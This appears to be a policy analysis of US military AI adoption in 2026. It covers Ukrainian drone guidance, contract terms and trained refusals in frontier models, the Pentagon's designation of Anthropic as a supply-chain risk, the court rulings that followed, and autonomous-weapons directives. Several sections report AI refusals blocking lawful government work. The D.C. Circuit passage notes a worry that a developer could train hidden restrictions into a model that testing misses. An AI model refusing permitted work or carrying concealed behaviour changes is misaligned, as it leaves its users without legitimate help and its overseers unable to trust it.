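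None of this measures how quickly Chinese units are putting AI into regular use, which the argument for speed depends on. Steckler gives a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on China's pace. He argues that to use autonomous drones well, the US would have to redesign its doctrine, training, force structure and supply chains, and that a major war might not leave time for that. This is a good reason to start early but a weaker reason to skip steps, because the slow work he describes is mostly reorganization.

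### Fast iteration in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers better evidence than Iran that faster adoption brings an advantage, because both sides adapt constantly and each can hurt the other. Most of the drones used there are cheap first-person-view models, which a pilot steers through a video link. If the other side jams the link, the drone is usually lost. Ukrainian companies responded with terminal guidance, software that keeps a drone flying toward the pilot's chosen target after the signal drops. One of them, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module for $300 per drone.

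A CSIS study from March 2025, which Steckler cites, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, a unit needs about a fifth as many drones to reach the same number of targets. Strike precision remained low, however, and every drone still needed at least one human pilot.

According to the defense analyst Olena Kryzhanivska, senior Ukrainian leaders at first resisted first-person-view drones, and later drones controlled through a fiber optic cable, because they seemed low-tech. The delay gave Russia an early advantage before demand from the front overrode those doubts. This directly supports the second premise. But fiber optic drones aren't AI systems, and Ukraine's speed included quickly choosing the simpler tool when it worked better. Soldiers adopted these drones because a cable can't be jammed, which makes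 them an alternative to autonomy as a solution to jamming.

Feedback seems to make this speed useful. American drones backed by large investments did badly in Ukraine early on, and Ukrainian soldiers said so. Some US firms then began developing and testing their products on the battlefield, and their drones have since flown thousands of missions. Testing in combat is tolerable for a cheap drone that flies once, but not for an air defense system that might mistake friendly aircraft for missiles.

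The US Army's pairing of Apache helicopters with Shadow drones shows how adoption can go wrong without feedback. The pairing began in 2014, and it soon became clear that it did not make units more effective. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed to combat. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons, says that officers at his level had no good way to report the problem, and that the Army named his squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army continued the program until 2025 and was still publishing papers praising it months after announcing that it would end.

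## Limits that developers place on military use

The third premise of the speed argument is that the limits developers place on their models are one of the things slowing military adoption. "Limits" can mean a company's published policy, a contract term, a refusal trained into a model, or the law. These differ in who can remove them and in whether they can stop anyone at the moment of use.

Suppose an officer wants a language model to rank targets for a drone strike. The developer's published policy may forbid this, but the company can rewrite the policy at any time or exempt a particular customer. A contract term is firmer, since both sides agreed to it, but it is hard to enforce in time to stop the use. Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that a contractor who objects to a use usually has to pursue a dispute that takes months or years. If the officer uses the model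 through Palantir, the relevant term may also be in an agreement between Palantir and the developer.

A model's refusal blocks a request immediately. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritize airstrike targets, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Developers can also run separate programs, called classifiers, that screen requests and answers. Neither safeguard can detect whether an officer has a lawful order, so both can block legitimate work. The government must follow the law whichever model it uses, and a supplier can't waive that obligation.

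### How the companies loosened their terms

Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses. In June 2024, Anthropic began making exceptions to its policy to let selected agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence. That November, Meta, whose terms barred military use of its Llama models, opened them to US national security agencies and their contractors. In February 2025, Google dropped its ban on surveillance uses and on technologies mainly meant to injure people.

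CDAO (2025) announced Anthropic's July 2025 Pentagon contract together with contracts for Google, OpenAI and xAI, all with the same spending ceiling. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of these contracts, which the outlet sued to obtain. All four companies agreed to help refine their models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems" and to comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, so the Pentagon was paying Anthropic, among others, to speed up adoption.

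Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the limits the companies say they set. Her claim goes a bit far, because Anthropic's limit covered only fully autonomous weapons, and an autonomous system can be something other than a weapon, such as a supply truck.

Developers loosened the trained refusals too. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude that refuse less often when they handle classified material. The Pentagon wanted something similar from OpenAI. A contract document that the Pentagon released to The Intercept describes models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft, and that Pentagon officials proposed the phrase but the company rejected it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation.

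### The "any lawful use" clause

In the Department of War memorandum of January 9, 2026, Hegseth gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this second order can reasonably cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms, since a model that refuses a lawful request is still constrained even if the contract allows that use.

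The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, drafted a similar clause. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, the clause would give the government an irrevocable license to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract, but does not define that phrase. Tillipman adds that the draft would prohibit AI systems from refusing work because of the supplier's own policies.

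Hegseth accepts some limits on how a model answers, but the department wants to write them itself. In the same paragraph as his objection, he barred models with ideological "tuning". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the contract templates that the Pentagon issued in October to enforce the White House's version of that rule. Suppliers must now document how their models comply.

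According to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the eight companies that supply AI on classified networks agreed to do so "for lawful operational use". Their terms differ. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a contract that permits "all lawful purposes" but bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the safeguards it runs around the model. It provides the model only through the cloud and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the users.

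Google accepted less control over how the Pentagon uses its AI. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* cites a report by The Information that, under one clause, the system "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight and control. But Google cannot veto lawful military decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the clause "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms.

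Anthropic wanted prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI's prohibitions refer to existing law and policy, so in practice the Pentagon interprets them. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to those laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by rewriting its rules. Tillipman notes that outsiders can't judge how well this works without seeing the full contract.

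### Presidential Memorandum 11

On June 5, 2026, President Trump applied the same approach to the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security establishment. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), has four pillars: adoption, adaptation of commercial models to government needs, assurance, and accountability.

The assurance pillar contains two very different requirements. The first is that AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", with testing to confirm it, which is close to what engineers mean by assurance. The second is that agencies ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade a system the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The second requirement concerns who controls a system, so one that often misidentifies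 its targets could still meet it.

Kane and Chaudhry correctly point out that Trump directed no funding to assurance. They also complain that he named no office to be responsible for it, but he did make the Pentagon, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for some of the planning. He gave them 120 days to write a joint assurance strategy and standard test methods.

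Trump also ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars, as far as the law allows. The order covers subcontractors, so it would apply to a model inside Palantir's software. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets the order as telling agencies to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Kane and Chaudhry interpret it the same way. That is very likely what Trump meant, given the dispute with Anthropic. But the order never mentions usage policies, so an agency would have to show that a particular limit conflicts with one of the pillars.

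The order's ban on preventing use is the most obvious candidate for a rule against developers' limits, and it fits OpenAI's safeguards better than Anthropic's contract terms. OpenAI runs and updates a classifier that can block a request immediately, whereas a contract term gives a company grounds to complain or leave but doesn't stop a running program. Read literally, the order threatens safeguards that the Pentagon had accepted three months earlier.

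In Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, gives a milder reading, in which the phrase about government knowledge and approval covers disabling and degrading as well as modifying. A safeguard the Pentagon has approved would then be allowed.

### The government's case

Officials argue that elected leaders, not companies, should decide how the armed forces use AI within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). Trump complained that the company wanted the Pentagon to obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" (Gates, 2026, *Legal Report*). Emil Michael said more calmly that the military's rules and policies can't be in private hands (Toh and Mullins,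 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*).

Some of the Pentagon's critics share this worry. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that it was worrying for companies to make wartime decisions that are the obligation of states.

An "any lawful use" clause lets the executive branch alone decide what limits apply. Tillipman writes that the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment", and Nguyen argues that the authority to set these limits belongs to Congress. The premise is therefore a better argument for a statute than for a contract clause. It also counts against leaving the limits to companies permanently, because companies are not elected.

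The second premise is that forces can't depend on a supplier's consent in a crisis. This is plainly true of a supplier that could switch off its model during an operation. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it.

But according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Anthropic was willing either to continue under its existing contract or to help the Pentagon wind the work down. Trump and Hegseth ended the relationship. The Pentagon was dependent because it had only one supplier, which Michael told Vincent had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". It could largely fix this by hiring several suppliers and requiring notice before any of them leaves, without making any of them drop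 a usage limit.

Officials also want uniform terms because mixed ones slow deployment, which is a sensible concern for a department with eight suppliers. Maven's users, for example, can now ask either ChatGPT or Grok a question. If each developer prohibited different uses, someone would have to check the rules before switching, or the whole platform would have to follow the strictest set.

This concern is also more about suppliers having different limits than about how strict those limits are, so a short list of forbidden uses shared by every supplier would solve it just as well. OpenAI proposed something like this when it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. The "any lawful use" approach has not produced uniformity, since OpenAI controls its safety settings and Google must adjust its own on request. Someone also still has to decide what is lawful in each case.

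### The developers' case

Anthropic limited the use of its models in weapons because it judged current models not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. But HalluLens tests memory, so it is weak evidence of how well a model can recognize a tank, and models are improving quickly. A better reason for caution is that nobody has published evidence that these models can select and attack targets reliably on their own.

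One reply is that reliability varies from system to system and the customer can test for it, but a contractual ban would still apply to a system that had passed. Anthropic could agree in advance on a test that would lift the ban, although both sides would need to trust whoever ran it. Kane and Chaudhry doubt that the Pentagon can currently do such testing, and say this weakens its claim to be the sole judge of appropriate use.

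The limit on surveillance is meant to cover gaps in the law. Much of the law on searches predates software that can combine millions of records into profiles of individuals, so a government could legally monitor people on a large scale. The best objection is that closing such gaps is a legislature's job, and that a company can restrict only its own model. If Anthropic refuses, an agency can run the same analysis on a competitor's product.

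The developers' third premise, that a supplier may decline to sell, is the hardest to dispute, and the Pentagon has sometimes accepted it. In February 2026 Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. The Pentagon still signed a classified deal with Google two months later. But Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic remove its safeguards.

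Anthropic's position differed from Google's because its model was already part of Maven, and withdrawing it could do real damage. A company that never bids leaves the armed forces as they were. That difference justifies requiring a long notice period, but not requiring the company to serve every lawful purpose in the meantime.

### Buying Americans' data in bulk

Data brokers sell location data collected by phone apps. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told a senator in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. An agency that takes this view can buy records of the movements of millions of Americans without a warrant and use a language model to work out who they are and whom they meet.

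A plain "any lawful use" clause would permit this. Anthropic's limit would forbid it, at least if the analysis was broad enough to count as mass surveillance. Google's contract language discourages it, but Google couldn't stop it.

OpenAI's terms changed within days. After a public backlash, the company announced new language on March 2 that prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through data bought from brokers. On its face, this goes further than the law, and it came only days after the Pentagon had refused Anthropic's limits. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe this provision was in the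 contract.

The wording also leaves room for doubt, because the new terms forbid only "intentional" surveillance and begin with "consistent with applicable laws". Suppose an analyst asks which phones visited a foreign consulate in Houston last year, and the model returns the home addresses of 4,000 Americans. The analyst could say the target was the consulate and the Americans were incidental. Tillipman thinks this qualifier could nullify the prohibition, and a former Pentagon official called it a "get out of jail free card".

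Either the Pentagon accepted a real limit on a lawful activity, which shows it can work under such limits, or the limit has little force. In both cases the government's appeal to elected officials is weak here, because the Pentagon's lawyers, not Congress, decided that the armed forces may do this. A company's refusal is a poor substitute for a law, but it may be one of the few checks until Congress acts.

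### A weapon that loses its link

The guidance modules used in Ukraine are an easy case, because a pilot has already chosen the target when jamming cuts the link. The case is harder if the link fails before anyone has chosen a target, because the drone must then pick one itself or give up the mission.

This example best supports the government's second premise. A unit under heavy jamming can't ask anyone for permission, including the developer, and an enemy whose drones could keep attacking despite the jamming would have a serious advantage. The developers' argument about reliability is also most persuasive here, because jamming that stops a pilot from choosing a target also stops anyone from calling off a mistaken attack.

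In practice, though, the usage policies of frontier developers have little effect on this weapon. Their largest models run in data centers, which a jammed drone can't reach. OpenAI relies on this when it argues that supplying its model only through the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons. The drone needs a small program on board, and other companies, including the Harpy's maker, already make such programs. The Intercept also cites an August 2026 report in the New York Times on fully autonomous drones guided by machine learning software on Nvidia chips.

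A frontier model could still contribute beforehand, by choosing the search area or writing the drone's software. It is unclear whether this would count as "independently" directing an autonomous weapon under OpenAI's contract. Anthropic's limit might exclude more of this work. If it did, the Pentagon could reasonably complain that a policy about reliability in combat was delaying ordinary programming. The limit on weapons could therefore matter in the future, mostly in borderline cases.

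### How much adoption the limits had delayed

The two disputed limits, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, had probably delayed very little by February 2026. Both were in force while Claude became the first frontier model on classified networks and spread through Maven. The military was using Claude in the Iran campaign while Anthropic and the Pentagon were still arguing over the limits. Tillipman reports that, according to Anthropic, its Pentagon contracts had never included either use.

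Some delay could go unnoticed, since an office that knows a use is off limits may never propose it. Refusals could also have slowed ordinary users, and the request for "minimal refusal rates" suggests that officials thought they had. But a developer can train a model to answer more questions about artillery or airstrikes while keeping both disputed limits. Anthropic had already begun to do this for classified work.

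Removing Claude took much longer than a routine update. Trump gave the order on February 27, and on September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He said the change had "been great", and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Even if Michael is right, the Pentagon could have added the newer models without removing Claude.

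The dispute left the Pentagon with more suppliers, which helps in a field where the best model changes every few months. It also took up more than six months of engineering and security work that could have gone into new uses. The best evidence for the third premise would be a project that either limit had stalled. Hegseth and Michael had good reason to name one, but they mostly argued about who should make the rules.

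## The Anthropic dispute and the courts

The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for nearly two years before declaring the company a security risk. Throughout that time, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. A Pentagon agency still gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and CDAO awarded it a two-year contract in July 2025. These details come from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling of a federal trial court in San Francisco. Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

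### From the contract to the removal order

The disagreement began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. From December 4 to March 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

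Michael later described two incidents that had worried him. At a meeting on December 4, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to either limit. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the January 3 raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. But the Pentagon's best complaint was probably that a commander would have to phone a company in the middle of an operation, which is a real problem even if the call is only about exceptions.

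Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto. Anthropic had until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

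Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing the designation and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that makes Army uniforms from using Claude for its payroll.

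After the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on March 2, Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here". On March 5 (March 6 in the appeals court's account), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered department offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. When that period ended at the start of September, the department still had some classified work to move.

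On May 1 the Pentagon announced that it had widened classified access from one developer to eight companies. Several mainly sell chips or cloud computing, so the number of competing models grew less than the number of suppliers. Still, the Pentagon no longer depended on a single developer's consent. Both court cases continued because they concerned what Hegseth had decided in March.

### Two laws and two courts

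Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. The law firm Jones Walker describes one, enacted in 2011, as a narrow statute to protect the defense industrial base. The other dates from 2018 and applies across federal procurement. The two laws define a supply chain risk in similar words, but the few differences mattered a great deal.

| | 2011 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
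| Who might do harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, September 25, 2026 |

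Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under the 2018 law, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. It had to win both to clear its name, and a loss in either would let Hegseth keep Claude out of Pentagon contracts.

Neither law supports a boycott as broad as the one Hegseth announced, and the government's lawyers did not defend one. They told the San Francisco court that military contractors could keep using Claude for their other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They also said that a designation under the 2011 law would not even stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for one of the Pentagon's national security systems, although the Pentagon could forbid that separately.

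### The finding of retaliation

On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the 2011 law. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers by lawful means. The administration then removed the labels and let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The government appealed, but the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

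Lin's final ruling on August 27 favored Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. To prove this, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech.

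Much of the evidence came from the government's own statements. Michael had written that Anthropic's risk level rose partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin also thought the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Michael was still negotiating after the designation, and by April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, for cybersecurity.

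This is strong evidence that the public ban and the boycott, which went far beyond choosing another supplier, were retaliation. It is less conclusive about the designation, because on February 24 Hegseth had tied the threat of designation to a contract term and had not asked Anthropic to stop criticizing the government. Lin answered that Anthropic had kept the same limits for two years without anyone calling it a risk, and that the threat came only after the dispute was in the news.

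She also examined whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, as Michael claimed in his memo. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

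Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet the 2011 law's definition of a supply chain risk, and that the government had shown no urgency that justified acting before hearing from the company. Anthropic lost one constitutional claim, about the separation of powers, and its claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

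### The D.C. Circuit and "manipulate"

The judges in Washington were more receptive to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 they refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they reviewed it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war. They did agree to hear the case quickly.

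Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's September 25 opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. He pointed out that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The argument over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

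The refusals are weaker evidence than they sound, at least if they include the one that government lawyers repeatedly cited in San Francisco. That refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The version for national security users has no safeguard that can block a request, although Anthropic's training still shapes how it behaves.

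Katsas then applied the 2018 law to these facts, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main passages of his ruling. He held that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. He reasoned that when Anthropic trains Claude to refuse a task, it changes how the product operates and denies the user a function. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

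The wording gives this reading some support, because Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law where the older law has "an adversary". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition, so each court could be right about the statute it interpreted.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so should cover only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had put its limits in a contract and defended them openly. Henderson concluded that Congress did not intend the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

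Henderson's reading seems better because the majority's is hard to limit. Suppose a mapping program stops working when its license expires. Under that reading, the supplier would apparently be manipulating the product, because it designed the program to deny a function, although nobody would call this a security threat. An agency head must also find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, which should rule out absurd cases. But those checks protect suppliers only if courts apply them strictly. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) makes a different criticism, that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

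The two courts disagree on free speech. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Lin had read the same memo by Michael and found that the Pentagon was retaliating against the company for its speech.

### Speed in the majority's reasoning

Katsas accepted a version of the speed argument when he answered Anthropic's point that it cannot access a model once it is installed. He wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He reasoned that the Pentagon needs new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic could use training to add a restriction to a new version that the Pentagon would discover only in use.

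This is a sensible worry about buying AI, and faster updating makes it worse, because Hegseth's goal of using new models within 30 days of release leaves little time to look for hidden changes. But the worry applies to every developer, since they all train their models. It is a reason to test each version carefully, which the Pentagon already had a process for doing. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, suggested a less intrusive solution, which was to make the purchase of each new version conditional, Courthouse News reported. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because tests can miss a restriction that appears only in rare circumstances.

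The majority also did not require Hegseth to find out which contractors used Claude, for what, and whether either limit affected their work. The judges accepted his choice of "a clean break" over the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every use. But the Pentagon went on using Claude for more than six months, including in the Iran campaign. That was long enough to examine at least the most important uses while it looked for replacements. Anthropic had raised a similar objection in March, saying the Pentagon was contradicting itself by requiring continued service while banning contractors from using Claude.

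The courts also disagreed about whether the Pentagon had time to hear from Anthropic first. The 2018 law requires notice and a chance to respond before a designation, except in urgent cases. The majority said any mistake here was harmless, because Anthropic responded after the Pentagon sent its supporting documents on March 19, and Hegseth rejected its arguments on June 3. It also held that the need to move quickly made a later hearing constitutional. A company might reasonably doubt that an official will listen as carefully after publicly announcing a "final" decision.

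### What the courts left undecided

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits were wise. In her March ruling, *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin described them as part of "an important public debate", but she ruled on the government's response. The Washington majority left the matter to the executive branch. Katsas wrote that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to "balance the competing risks", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. He called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that a constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A model that follows instructions but picks the wrong target could also make an operation fail, but the judges did not have to compare the two risks.

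Whether the designation will last is also unsettled. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse wrote that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He noted that the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

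For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts and from the work that contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies from Trump's ban, and its commercial business from Hegseth's boycott. Both courts accept that the Pentagon can choose another supplier.

### What other suppliers can expect

Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming a "national security threat". Losing a contract is an ordinary business risk, but a designation can frighten away customers who have nothing to do with the military. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns after the March announcements, and the company told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

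Contractors may also avoid Claude more widely than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A small contractor may find that easier than proving which employees used Claude for which project. The trade association CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) about the resulting uncertainty for contractors.

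The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. That is true of every supplier of a system that the armed forces depend on, so it doesn't show which suppliers the Pentagon should exclude.

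The ruling could also apply to OpenAI. On the majority's reading, the classifier OpenAI uses to block requests seems to be a way of manipulating a product to deny a function. The Pentagon agreed to this safeguard, so it has little reason to object now, but a later secretary could decide that it had become a risk.

A developer that wants to sell to the Pentagon can accept "any lawful use", or get its limits approved and hope they stay approved. Hiding a restriction would be much worse than disclosing it, because concealment would look like sabotage even under Henderson's reading. The safest course for a company with firm limits is not to bid. The eight agreements of May suggest that few large suppliers have stayed out so far, but if more did, the Pentagon would have fewer models to adopt.

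## Limits set by Congress and Pentagon policy

Besides the limits that companies set on military AI, the Pentagon has its own rules on autonomous weapons, and in 2026 Congress began writing some too. The Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own rules, but only Congress can change a statute. The waiver board that Hegseth set up in January, for example, can waive only non-statutory requirements.

A general who thinks the review of a new drone is taking too long can ask for a waiver if a Pentagon directive requires the review. If a law requires it, the general has to wait unless Congress wrote a waiver into the law.

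### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). The text that replaced it, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each shot, because a commander can also exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where a weapon will operate, for how long and against what.

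The directive never defines "appropriate", but some of its other requirements are fairly concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or seek the operator's input. Trained operators must be able to see its status and switch its functions on and off. The armed services must test it in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The directive still allows "acceptable levels" of unintended attacks "while meeting mission objectives".

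An autonomous weapon usually needs two senior reviews. Before formal development, the Pentagon's policy chief, its research and engineering chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Emil Michael, the research and engineering chief, could therefore block a weapon at this stage, although he is one of the main advocates of adopting military AI quickly. Before fielding, the acquisition chief replaces him as a reviewer. The reviewers check seven things each time, including the legal review and the testing.

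Many weapons don't need these reviews. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what a person has selected, are exempt, and that probably includes the guidance modules used in Ukraine. The person may select a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden attacks are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as missiles. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit this exemption. An American weapon that worked like the Harpy, choosing which radars to attack, would need both reviews. The deputy defense secretary can waive them for "urgent military need".

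### What the directive allows and leaves out

The directive does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon. It sets out how to approve weapons that select and attack targets with no further input from an operator. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, a news site, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", which is wrong, at least as a description of the text. People choose the targets for strikes planned in Maven, but the directive doesn't require that of every weapon.

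The limit on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's contract applies only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the relevant policy is this directive, the contract seems to allow any autonomous weapon that has passed the reviews.

The directive also excludes cyber operations, mines and any system that is not a weapon. The last exclusion probably covers much of the software that headquarters use to find and rank targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

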